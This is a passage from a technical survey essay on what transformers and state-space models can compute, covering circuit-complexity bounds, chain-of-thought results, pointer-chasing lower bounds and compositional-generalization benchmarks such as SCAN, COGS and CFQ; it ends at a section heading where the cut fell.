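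Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits with majority gates. They assumed log precision, meaning the number of bits per number grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Majority gates can add a long list of numbers in a fixed number of steps, so a fixed number of attention layers can be converted into a fixed-depth circuit. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), if precision stays constant as the prompt grows, these transformers can solve only problems in the smaller class AC0.

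SSMs might seem better suited to tracking a changing situation, since they update a state token by token. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4, Mamba and similar designs also lie in TC0. An update that is linear in the state can be unrolled into one sum. In the first SSM example, with a multiplier of 0.5 and the inputs 4, 2 and 6, the final state of 8 equals

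0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 6

and a circuit can compute all three terms at the same time. This works whenever the matrix is the same at every token or is diagonal, which covers the standard designs. The step-by-step appearance of the state adds nothing that a shallow parallel circuit could not do.

The swap problem is in NC1, the class of problems solved by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a circuit can track swaps by combining neighbouring ones in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. In 1989, Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A transformer or standard SSM with a fixed number of layers can therefore track swap sequences of any length only if TC0 equals NC1, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Merrill and colleagues show that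 tracking a chess position is just as hard when the text gives only the starting and target squares of each move.

This happens only with five or more objects. With four or fewer, the rearrangements form what is called a solvable group, which can be broken down into simpler steps that behave like counting. A light switch is the simplest case, because its final position depends only on whether the number of presses is odd.

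The conclusion depends on a conjecture that may be very hard to prove. According to Merrill and colleagues, nobody has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. Chen and colleagues explain that even a modest proof of this kind for unmasked transformers would settle long-standing questions about circuits. Their own theorem avoids this obstacle by using the mask and limiting the model's size, whereas TC0 allows any polynomial size.

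The number of layers also needs to grow only slowly with the number of swaps. Repeatedly combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds, so a transformer that did one round per layer could track them in about 20 layers. The theorem implies that no fixed number of layers works for every length, but it leaves open whether transformers can track swap sequences as long as those in ordinary text.

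### Designs that escape part of the limit

An SSM can track the ball if the matrix that updates its state is non-diagonal and can change from token to token. For example, the state can have five numbers, one per position, with a 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. The token for "swap first and third" supplies a matrix that exchanges the first and third numbers, so (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Swapping third and fifth then gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). A diagonal matrix couldn't make these exchanges because it only rescales each number.

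Merrill and colleagues tested an SSM whose matrix depends on the token in this way. A single layer learned to compose rearrangements of five objects, as did a simple recurrent network. S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the task. Merrill and colleagues left open whether such designs would work well in large language models.

Designs with diagonal matrices also differ in what they can track. Kozachinskiy and colleagues report that Mamba cannot even track a light switch, a task in TC0. Shakerinava and others proved in 2026 that, at finite precision, a more general kind of diagonal SSM can track any solvable group and nothing beyond that, so it could follow four cups but not five. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also mention a 2026 result, again conditional on standard conjectures, that hybrids of attention and recurrent layers can do a task that neither kind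 of layer can do alone.

None of these SSM designs avoids the pointer-chasing bound. Zubić and colleagues' 2026 theorem covers any token-dependent matrix, and the summary of d² + d numbers exists in every case. A token-dependent matrix helps when the whole situation fits into a small state, as with five cups, but not when each step requires a look-up in a large table.

### Searches and logarithmic memory

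Peng and colleagues also give a result for transformers of any fixed depth, but it depends on a conjecture about memory. L is the class of problems that a program can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to track a few positions in the text. NL is the corresponding class for a program that can also make lucky guesses. The conjecture, which most theorists believe, is that NL is larger than L.

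A transformer with a fixed number of layers lies in L, because a program can recompute any number in the layers below whenever it needs it, instead of storing it. Deciding from a list of direct flights whether there is a route between two cities seems to need more memory. A program that always guessed the right next flight would only need to remember the current city, but without such guesses it has to try alternatives and keep track of them. This problem is among the hardest in NL, so a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve it for every list unless L equals NL. Nor can it evaluate every circuit described in the prompt unless L equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, which contains NL. Particular circuits can be easier to evaluate, such as those for multiplication, which is in TC0. Zubić and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to standard SSMs.

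This theorem is about tasks with a choice at each step, so it does not cover questions like the one about Chopin's father. Each person has one father, so following the chain never requires a guess, and a program needs to remember only the current name. Peng and colleagues note that even for tasks with choices, the theorem applies only when the number of steps exceeds the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about 20 for a prompt of a million tokens.

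### What written steps add

A transformer that writes intermediate text can reread the whole prompt after every line, which removes the limit on how many steps it can do in a row. Chen and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer can do their L-step task by writing L intermediate results, although a small L-layer transformer cannot do it in one pass. This was the first proof that written steps help that did not depend on a conjecture.

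A much stronger result covers circuits in general. A model can evaluate a circuit by writing the output of one gate at a time. Attention looks up the gate's two inputs in the prompt or earlier lines, and the feed-forward network applies the gate's rule. Tracking the five cups, for example, takes one line per swap. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof by Li and others that a transformer of constant depth and precision can simulate any circuit of T gates this way in T written steps. A program that runs in polynomial time corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, so polynomially many steps cover all of P. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) summarizes the work as showing that they also cover P/poly, a larger class that allows a different circuit for each input length.

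Other theorems set a minimum number of written steps. Peng and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer with H heads, embedding dimension d and p-bit precision needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written steps to follow a long enough chain of look-ups in one table of n entries. In the proof, Alice and Bob each hold half the table, and each written step lets them exchange H(d + 1)p bits in each direction. If there are fewer steps than look-ups, they have too few rounds to follow the chain with so little communication.

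The chain in the proof has about √(n/(Hdp)) look-ups, so the theorem requires about one written step per look-up, which is what a person with a pencil would use. With the constants in the proof and a layer of the size used before, the theorem covers a chain of ten look-ups only when the table has at least about 200 billion entries. For shorter tables, fewer steps might be enough. A related result has no such threshold. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, Barceló and others proved that one layer of any size needs exactly k steps for k look-ups if each head copies from a single token instead of averaging. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) adapts a technique from circuit theory to prove further bounds for transformers of this type.

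Zubić and colleagues' 2025 paper has a similar theorem for a one-layer SSM, in which the number of steps must be at least on the order of √(n log n) / (dp). They describe this growth as a serious weakness. Their definition lets the layer read its earlier steps and then the entire prompt again before each new step, which gives the model an advantage. An SSM in ordinary use reads the prompt once, and their 2026 paper examines that case.

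### Writing after reading and writing while reading

Once an SSM has read the prompt, it computes everything it writes from its final state, so further text can rearrange what that state contains but cannot recover a fact the model has dropped. Zubić and colleagues (2026) prove that steps written after the prompt leave their lower bound unchanged, because the last player in the game receives the same messages as before and can work out all the written steps alone. Such steps may still help with tasks that do not run into this limit.

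The result changes if the model may write while it reads. After each prompt token, the SSM writes a token containing both that prompt token and its current state. It then reads the token it wrote and updates its state. This lets the update depend on both the prompt token and the current state, which is not possible in an ordinary SSM layer.

With this method, one layer can imitate any program that reads its input once and fits in the same memory. For a chain of look-ups with x first, such a program stores little more than the value it is looking for, its position in the current table and the entry it has found. This takes about 40 bits for tables of 1,024 entries, however many functions there are. The method doubles the number of updates and may lose some of the parallel processing that makes SSMs fast to train. The written tokens are lists of exact numbers, so a language model could not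 simply write them as text.

When a model writes between the tokens it reads, only the total number of bits in its state matters. In an ordinary layer, how those bits are divided also matters, and one number of 2p bits cannot always replace two numbers of p bits. Updating two p-bit numbers uses a 2 × 2 matrix and two added numbers, which allows up to 2⁶ᵖ different updates. Updating one 2p-bit number uses one multiplier and one added number, which allows only 2⁴ᵖ.

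The equivalence also means that an SSM that writes while it reads can do no more than a one-pass program with about as much memory. If the prompt lists 1,024 random facts and the question comes last, a one-pass program has to store all 10,240 bits. An SSM with a smaller state will therefore get some of these questions wrong, no matter when or how much it writes, unless it can read the prompt again.

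## What the lower bounds can and cannot settle

Zubić and colleagues (2025) place the sentence about symbolic reasoning directly after the proof for one layer, and they support it on the grounds that accurate composition over large domains takes a wide model. This supports a conclusion about symbolic reasoning only if a system applying rules would not need the extra capacity. We can test that assumption by giving a symbolic program the same memory and the same view of the prompt as the layer.

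### A program under the same limits

Peng and colleagues put no limit on what Faye, Grace and Xavier can compute. However well Faye reasons, Xavier will still fail if her message is too short. The strategy that comes close to their bound, in which Faye sends exact values for as much of the table as she can, is symbolic. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a system has fitted a pattern loosely or is following a rule with part of the table missing.

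The theorem also limits approximation. Since f is random, an answer close to the right one is no better than any other wrong answer. A layer below the size threshold gets f(g(x)) wrong on a fixed share of questions, so it neither applies the rule nor approximates the function. A larger layer might do either, and one that had memorized an enormous table would easily exceed the threshold.

How a program compares with an SSM depends on the order of the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists g and f, with 1,024 entries each, and names x only at the end. A Python program that reads the prompt once must hold 10,240 bits, just as an SSM must. With half that memory, it gives the wrong answer at least one time in six, as Xavier does when he receives half the table. The program fails for lack of memory even though it follows explicit rules, so an SSM's failure under the same limit is no evidence that it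 can't follow rules.

If x comes first, 21 bits of memory are enough for the program, compared with about 40 for the one described earlier. Ten bits hold the item it is looking for, which it replaces with the entry it finds, and ten hold its position in the current table. The last bit records whether it has already found its entry in this table. Zubić and colleagues leave out this bit when they describe the program in their 2026 paper, and without it the program fails on the functions used earlier. After finding that g takes 1 to 3, it would look up 3 in the same table, then 4, and finish with 2.

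With 21 bits, the program is always right. A one-layer SSM with ten 16-bit numbers has 160 bits of state, but its error rate on random functions is at least 27.6 percent. In this case the bound does separate the two kinds of machine. The program replaces its stored item only if the current entry is the one it is looking for, which a single SSM layer cannot do. The 2025 theorem puts x first, so it belongs to this case, the more favourable one for the paper's conclusion.

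A few more layers remove the gap, as the table shows for two functions on 1,024 items.

| Reader | x comes first | x comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Program that reads once | 21 bits are enough | at least 10,240 bits |
| One-layer SSM | at least 25 numbers of 16 bits | at least 640 numbers of 16 bits |
| Three-layer SSM | one 12-bit number per layer is enough | at least 214 numbers of 16 bits per layer |

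The one-layer SSM is at a disadvantage only when x comes first, since all three need the same 10,240 bits when x comes last. Zubić and colleagues based their 2025 conjecture about deeper SSMs on the idea that accurately passing information between layers would get harder with depth, but their 2026 construction passes it on without loss.

The gap returns for longer chains, since a narrow SSM with L layers cannot compose L + 3 functions on a large enough domain, while the program still needs only 21 bits for 1,024 items. But that bound comes from pointer chasing, a problem that two people with calculators also fail if they can exchange too few messages. The bound separates procedures by how many steps they take in a row, and a procedure with many or few steps can be symbolic.

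A defender of the 2025 conclusion could reply that a program stays the same when the table grows, while a network must get wider. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's old point about memory. It matters for SSMs, because a larger state needs more weights, which training must find. It matters much less for transformers. The two-layer transformer built by hand earlier needs only one more number per code each time the number of items doubles, much as a program needs longer addresses for a larger memory.

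Zubić and colleagues extend their claim to "other deep neural networks" on the grounds that SSMs are equivalent to transformers with linear attention and that both SSMs and transformers lie in TC0. Neither ground is enough. Linear attention has the same weakness as SSMs when the question comes last, but full attention does not. Membership in TC0 only sets an upper limit on what a model can compute, so two architectures in TC0 can still have very different abilities, as transformers and SSMs do in the *Indexing* results.

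### Finite memory and regular languages

The 2025 paper also proves that an SSM with finite precision can recognize only regular languages. A language here is any set of strings, such as all strings of correctly balanced brackets. A language is regular if some finite-state machine accepts exactly the strings in it. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and symbol determine the next state, and the machine accepts the string if it ends in a state marked "accept".

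An SSM whose state is d numbers with p bits each has at most 2^(dp) configurations, and the next configuration depends only on the current one and the next token. We can therefore build a finite-state machine whose states are these configurations and whose transitions follow the SSM's update rule. It starts in the SSM's initial configuration and accepts in the configurations where the SSM accepts. It passes through the same configurations as the SSM on every input, so the two accept the same strings.

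Suppose an SSM adds 1 to its state for every opening bracket, subtracts 1 for every closing one, and stores the result in two bits. It can distinguish nesting depths 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the equivalent finite-state machine has four states. The SSM cannot represent a depth of 4.

The proof applies to any device with a fixed amount of memory, whether or not it is a neural network or has a linear update. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has at most 2^137,438,953,472 configurations, so it too can recognize only regular languages and cannot check brackets nested to every possible depth, yet it runs symbolic programs. A finite-state machine is also about as symbolic as a device can be, since it consists entirely of explicit rules for moving between discrete states. The theorem is therefore no reason to deny that SSMs reason symbolically.

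Zubić and colleagues conclude that finite-precision SSMs are unsuitable for tasks such as checking brackets and detecting palindromes. In practice, this depends on how much memory the task requires. An SSM with 1,000 numbers of 16 bits can store up to 16,000 bits. A single 16-bit counter can track brackets nested up to 65,535 levels deep. To recognize a palindrome, a left-to-right reader has to remember the first half of the text, and 16,000 bits hold about 3,400 letters. Neither language is regular, but the memory needed grows with the logarithm of the depth for brackets and in proportion to the length for palindromes. An ordinary program with the same number of bits would have the same limits.

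### Multiplication is in TC0

According to the 2025 paper, in mid-2024 GPT-4 correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit number about 27 percent of the time, and Jamba, a hybrid of attention and SSM layers, did so 17 percent of the time. Zubić and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation is that transformers cannot express simple state tracking. They also follow Peng and colleagues in treating multiplication as an example of evaluating a circuit described in the prompt, which models in TC0 probably cannot do in general.

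A hard general problem can have easy cases, however. The circuit for multiplication is known in advance, so the model doesn't need to read it from the prompt, and it can be very shallow. In *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems*, Siu and Roychowdhury proved that polynomial-size circuits with only three layers of threshold gates can multiply two n-bit numbers. (A threshold gate switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level.) They credit Chandra and others with the first such constant-depth circuits.

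For example, 13 × 11 is 1101 × 1011 in binary. The first layer multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other at once. This gives the rows of long multiplication, equal to 13, 26, 0 and 104, which the circuit then has to add.

The bit worth 8 in the answer depends only on the columns worth 8 or less. The parts of the rows in those columns are worth 13, 10, 0 and 8, or 31 in total. The bit is 1 if dividing this total by 16 leaves a remainder of at least 8, which happens when the total is between 8 and 15, 24 and 31, 40 and 47, or 56 and 63. Four rows of at most 15 cannot add up to more than 60, so these ranges are enough. Two threshold gates in the second layer check each range. For the second range, one gate switches on at 24 and the other at 32. A total of 31 switches on only the first, so when the third layer combines the results, the bit is 1. The circuit finds the other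 bits in the same way at the same time, and the answer is 10001111, or 143.

The number of ranges grows only with the number of rows, so the circuit stays reasonably small. The weights would become very large for long numbers, but Siu and Roychowdhury use a theorem by Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov to replace them with small ones without adding a layer.

*Iterated multiplication in VTC^0* (2020) calls it "easy to show" that TC0 includes multiplication, but considerably harder to show that it includes division and the product of a long list of numbers. Both are in TC0, as Merrill and colleagues note in an appendix to the paper that placed SSMs in the class.

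Multiplication is in TC0, so the TC0 ceiling cannot explain why models fail at it. This does not prove that a transformer can multiply, because a transformer may be unable to do everything in TC0. A theorem about how the required resources grow with input length also couldn't explain a failure at one fixed length. There are only 8.1 million pairs of a four-digit and a three-digit number, so a large enough table could hold all their products.

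The ceiling does matter for other tasks. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC^0* (Chiang, 2024) gives the example of formulas such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1). A transformer can check that the brackets in such a formula match, but no transformer of fixed depth can work out whether every such formula is true, unless TC0 equals NC1. Earlier proofs assumed log precision, but Chiang proves that the ceiling remains even if the number of bits per number grows as any fixed power of the prompt's length.

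Neural networks use smooth units while circuits use on/off gates, but this difference also doesn't change the ceiling on what they can compute. Maass, Schnitger and Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Sigmoid versus Boolean Threshold Circuits* that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with moderate weights compute the same yes-or-no functions with either kind of unit.

### Expressible, learned and reliably executed

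The lower bounds and the matching constructions concern only what a model can express. Theorists have recently begun to prove results about which solutions training finds.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model only if its final answer is correct. The task resembles a long chain of look-ups. The prompt lists the links of two chains in any order and names a starting item, and the model has to name the last item in that item's chain. It may write down one item after another before answering. A one-layer transformer can follow the links one by one, but it can also earn nearly the full reward by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reaches the end, so a high score doesn't show which method a model uses.

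Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the direct method if a fixed share of the examples start close to the end of a chain. The model then also succeeds on starting points further from the end than any in training. If every example starts far from the end, the model behaves almost exactly as it did before training, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

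An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated item, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it jumps at one step in ten, it gets through two steps without jumping 81 percent of the time, and in those cases its reward depends on whether it moved in the right direction. It gets through 50 steps without jumping only about 0.5 percent of the time, so nearly every reward is random, and the model can learn nothing from random rewards.

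Experiments with an actual language model are consistent with this. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. It got 52.9 percent right after training only on that difficulty, 96.2 percent after training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, and 91.6 percent after training on a mixture of 1 to 10, which included no problems as hard as those in the test. On a simpler version of the task, in which each value depends on just one other, the researchers had a language model classify 100 of Qwen's correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen had traced the dependencies back from the question and then computed the values forward.

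This is better evidence for a learned procedure than a high score would be, because the researchers looked at the steps and the test went beyond the training range. It also fits Marcus's 1998 finding that the training examples determine whether a network finds a rule. However, the proof covers only a single layer with linear attention, trained under idealized conditions, and the model has to start with a slight preference for moving forward along the chain.

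A model can make mistakes when it runs a learned procedure. The theorem guarantees that each step is correct with probability at least 1 − ε, and the training time it allows for grows with 1/ε², so halving the error rate may take four times as long. Mistakes can therefore add up over a long run, although a model that has stepped backward can recover by going forward again. One of the two models also made mistakes when running Sah's arithmetic circuits, but in that case the cause was insufficient precision.

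Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, give an example of a procedure that transformers can express but training does not find. Their models must decide whether a list of actions achieves a goal. In one set of problems, the actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. In the strict version, a plan may add a colour only if the bag doesn't have it and remove it only if it does. A model can therefore tell whether red is in the bag by counting additions minus removals. In the looser version, adding red twice has the same effect as adding it once. After "add red, add red, remove red", the count is 1 but the bag contains no red, so the model has to find the last action that affected red.

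Others had already shown that a transformer can in principle verify plans of the looser type. Sarrof and colleagues nevertheless predicted that training on short plans would not produce a method that works on longer ones. They based this prediction on a programming language related to RASP, whose programs correspond to methods that should carry over to longer inputs. They trained small transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high on the strict version but fell with length on the looser one.

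In another of their tests, pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid switches that light and its neighbours on or off. Models did no better than chance on longer plans. Sarrof and colleagues then gave each press a separate name for every possible state of the lights it affects, which by my count turns 25 actions into 512, and the models generalized perfectly. This is probably because the plan now records the state of the relevant lights at every press, so the model no longer has to work it out. The prediction rests on an idealized account of training, in which training selects the simplest model that fits all short inputs.

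### Limits the authors state

Peng and colleagues prove their composition bound for one layer and only "suspect" that deeper transformers share the weakness. They describe their evidence from language models as anecdotal and accept that a short chain of thought can plausibly get around the bound for two functions. They also note that some earlier impossibility proofs applied only at unrealistic lengths, and that other researchers had found transformers that do those tasks reliably at every practical length.

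Zubić and colleagues restrict their 2025 claims to models used without outside help such as tree search, and accept that such help can make up for some of the limitations. Their 2026 paper is explicitly about expressiveness, not learning. It warns that training may have difficulty finding the exact comparison its construction relies on, and lists as an open problem whether standard training can find such solutions at all. It also gives a narrower but fair summary of the 2025 theorem, as showing that "single-layer SSMs struggle on the function composition task".

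### Questions a bound can answer

A designer can use a lower bound to learn what a task requires before training a model. The requirement may be more layers or more written steps. A small transformer needs a second layer to compose two functions, and an SSM needs more layers as the chain gets longer. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that, unless TC0 equals NC1, the number of written steps a fixed-depth transformer needs to find the end of a chain has to grow with the chain's length.

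In other cases, the architecture or the way people use it has to change. If an SSM lacks the memory to hold all the facts until it reaches the question, the designer can add attention layers or let the model read the prompt twice, or users can put the question first.

Some limits remain however much computing time a model has. *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers* proves that the length up to which a transformer can be prompted to produce every possible sequence grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt, even with unlimited context and computation. Experiments on Pythia, Llama and Qwen models confirmed this. Limits of this kind follow from counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many sequences of 101 tokens as there are prompts of 100. A model that always gives the same output for the same prompt can therefore produce at most one in 50,000 of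 those sequences from such prompts, and the same limit applies to any ordinary program.

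## Whether models handle new combinations of familiar parts

The proofs are about what a model's weights could compute. To find out what training produces, researchers test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They train a model on some combinations and test it on others. For example, a model might learn "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", and then have to carry out "jump twice". Someone who has learned the rule for "twice" can do this without further examples.

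### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means doing the action three times, and "and" keeps the two halves in order. With "after" instead of "and", the walking would come first. SCAN's 13 words form 20,910 commands.

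Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which dominated machine translation at the time. The best network's accuracy depended heavily on which commands they held out of training.

| Commands held out | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4 percent of the commands, about 840, still got about 93 percent of the rest right because it had already seen most of their parts. "Turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", whereas the networks never saw the jumping action as part of a longer sequence.

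Even the successful networks made odd mistakes. One could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn said real minds never have this kind of gap.

When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 percent. It reached 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. They had expected a rule-following system to show an all-or-nothing pattern instead.

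*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests whether models can translate sentences into logical formulas when familiar words and phrases appear in new roles. The formula for "Noah ate the cake" lists a cake and an eating event, with Noah as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training, and the test uses it as an object. In a harder part of the test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate", which occur only as objects in training, appear as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Transformers and recurrent networks got 96 to 99 percent right on ordinary test sentences but only 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations.

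In CFQ, a dataset introduced in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2019), models must write database queries that answer questions about films and people. The questions are generated from a set of rules, so the researchers know which rules produced each one. They can therefore split the data so that training and test use the same rules about equally often but combine them as differently as possible. Accuracy fell as the combinations differed more. Differences in the combinations explained 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11 to 22 percent.

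### Why the early scores were low

A transformer can express solutions to these tasks, so the low scores reflect what training found. *ALTA* (2024) describes a SCAN program that compiles into a transformer with 13 attention heads. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents a program for a variant of COGS, written in RASP, the language based on transformer operations. The program scores 100 percent on every type of new combination except one, where it scores 92 percent.

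Some of the difficulty in COGS came from its notation. The formulas number each noun by its place in the sentence, so in training a noun with a phrase like "on the plate" never had a low number. *ReCOGS* (Wu and others, 2023) showed that such incidental details strongly affect scores. Adding filler words such as "um" and moving some objects to the front varied the numbers without changing the meanings, and this raised transformers' scores on sentences with such a phrase in the subject from 0 to 20.5 percent.

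According to *ALTA*, no transformer had reliably solved SCAN's hard splits by 2024 without help from a symbolic system. Some researchers used such a system to generate extra training examples. Zhou and others broke the task into parts. For example, a prompt can have a language model translate "jump opposite left" and "walk thrice" separately and then join the results. But whoever writes the prompt supplies the rule for splitting commands, so success shows that the model can follow the rule, not that it would have found it in training.

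### Meta-learning for compositionality

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to train a standard transformer, inventing a new language for each practice problem. In one problem, the examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "dax fep" three red circles, and the network has to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. Because the words change meaning in each problem, the network cannot store their meanings in its weights and has to infer them from the examples and combine them.

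Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples in such a language and 10 new instructions to interpret. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time and the transformer 82.4 percent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5 percent of the time and the model 77.8 percent. The model's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled at random from its probabilities. Under this sampling, it made some of the same types of error as people, but Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training at about the human rate. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

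The method brought errors below 1 percent on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new words, including "jump", but these tests did not include new sentence structures. During training, the researchers kept swapping the meanings of words of the same type, which taught the network that verbs are interchangeable. The networks of 2017 had failed to learn this from the commands alone.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, dispute that the method meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Every rule in its training produced between two and eight circles, so "repeat five times" could occur but "repeat nine times" could not. They found that the model struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic on many problems within it. Lake and Baroni had reported that their best run could infer some rules absent from training,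 so the range is not a strict limit. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also conclude that such networks succeed only in a very narrow setting, if at all.

### Does scale produce it?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks by combining a few modules from a larger pool. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules from 16 and about 906,000 ways to choose 6 from 32, so training on every combination soon becomes impractical. They trained ordinary feed-forward networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the untrained tasks rose with the number of training tasks and the size of the network, and the number of training tasks needed to generalize grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Transformers needed even less data.

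But this worked only if the training tasks covered the modules well enough. Redhardt and colleagues prove that if one half of the modules never occurs together with the other half, several different rules for combining the halves fit the training data equally well. Even a symbolic program could not determine from that data which rule is correct.

Their networks also produced continuous numbers, which the researchers scored by how close they were to the correct values. Success therefore shows that a network can approximate well on new combinations, but not that it gets discrete answers exactly right.

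More data of the same kind may not help. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) returned to the hardest kind of COGS question, in which a phrase like "the pizza in the oven" becomes the subject. Adding 60 percent more sentences with the same structures changed accuracy from 2.1 to 1.7 percent. They then added new kinds of noun phrase one at a time, without including the tested combination in the training data.

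| Added to the training sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

Verb tenses add no new kind of noun phrase, and the gain from them was within the variation between training runs. According to Moisio and colleagues, the other gains arose because a network can more easily infer that noun phrases form one category when it sees many kinds of them in the same roles. In 120 variants of SCAN, accuracy on new verbs and on new structures rose similarly, from about 0–3 percent to 60–90 percent. The added variety also made the training and test combinations differ more, yet accuracy rose, which complicates the finding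 from CFQ.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found that the diversity of the data mattered more than its quantity in image recognition.

In larger language models, too, the right training examples help more than added size. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to chain two operations, such as "crop" and "downscale". Without any two-step examples in training, it solved none of the test tasks in 64 attempts each. With 100 examples it solved 18.3 percent, and with 250 it solved 33.6 percent. At 250 examples, a model half its size solved 29.6 percent and one four times its size solved 36.6 percent. No number of examples helped with some operations, including "crop", when they came second.

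### Combinations that only look new

Adding 2 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 2, so a model that has memorized the first procedure can get the second right without composing the two steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found that many apparent successes come from overlaps of this kind.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers on sequences of operations on strings, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Some models learned only from final answers, and others also learned to write out each intermediate result. The models that learned only from final answers got 70 to 80 percent right when every test sequence had the same effect as some training sequence, but almost none right when no test sequence did. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern.

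The clearest test used six random look-up tables, and no two sequences of tables had the same effect. Models trained only on final answers scored zero on new sequences, even those of two tables. When Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that does nothing, their score rose to nearly 100 percent, because "nothing, then table 3" has the same effect as "table 3, then nothing". Models that wrote out the intermediate results were nearly perfect with or without this operation.

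Those models instead lost accuracy when an operation appeared in a position where it had been rare in training, although the position would not matter to someone following a rule. The drop was larger with absolute position encodings, which represent each token's place in the sequence, than with relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens. Moisio and colleagues also used relative encodings in their SCAN experiments, with training settings mostly taken from a 2021 study by Csordás and others.

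### A transformer and a state-space model on the same test

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, compared transformers with the SSM Mamba on a test where a likely shortcut gives a wrong answer. The model sees a number followed by two symbols and has to apply the shift each symbol stands for, such as "three places to the right". There are four symbols, and 14 of the 16 ordered pairs follow this rule. The researchers gave the pair 3–4 an unrelated function and left 4–3 out of training. Given 4–3, a model that composes the shifts applies 4 and then 3, while one that treats mirrored pairs alike gives the answer for 3–4.

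A transformer can learn either solution, depending on how large its initial weights are. Mamba almost always composed when its initial weights were small and learned neither solution when they were large.

Mamba's state had little to do with this result, even though the result seems to favour the SSM. When the researchers stopped the state from carrying the number and symbols to later tokens, Mamba's answers barely changed. The information had instead passed through Mamba's convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. The convolution's weights differ by position, so it treats 3–4 and 4–3 differently. When the researchers made those weights equal, Mamba preferred the mirrored answer. On another task, matching a short sequence with its reversed copy, Mamba did no better than chance on new examples, while the transformer did well. All the models were small, so larger ones might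 behave differently.

Mamba's success on the unseen pair does not contradict the zero scores on random tables. With two shifts in a row, a network can add the number and both shifts at once without working out an intermediate value, but it can't do this with random tables.

### Telling a rule from coverage

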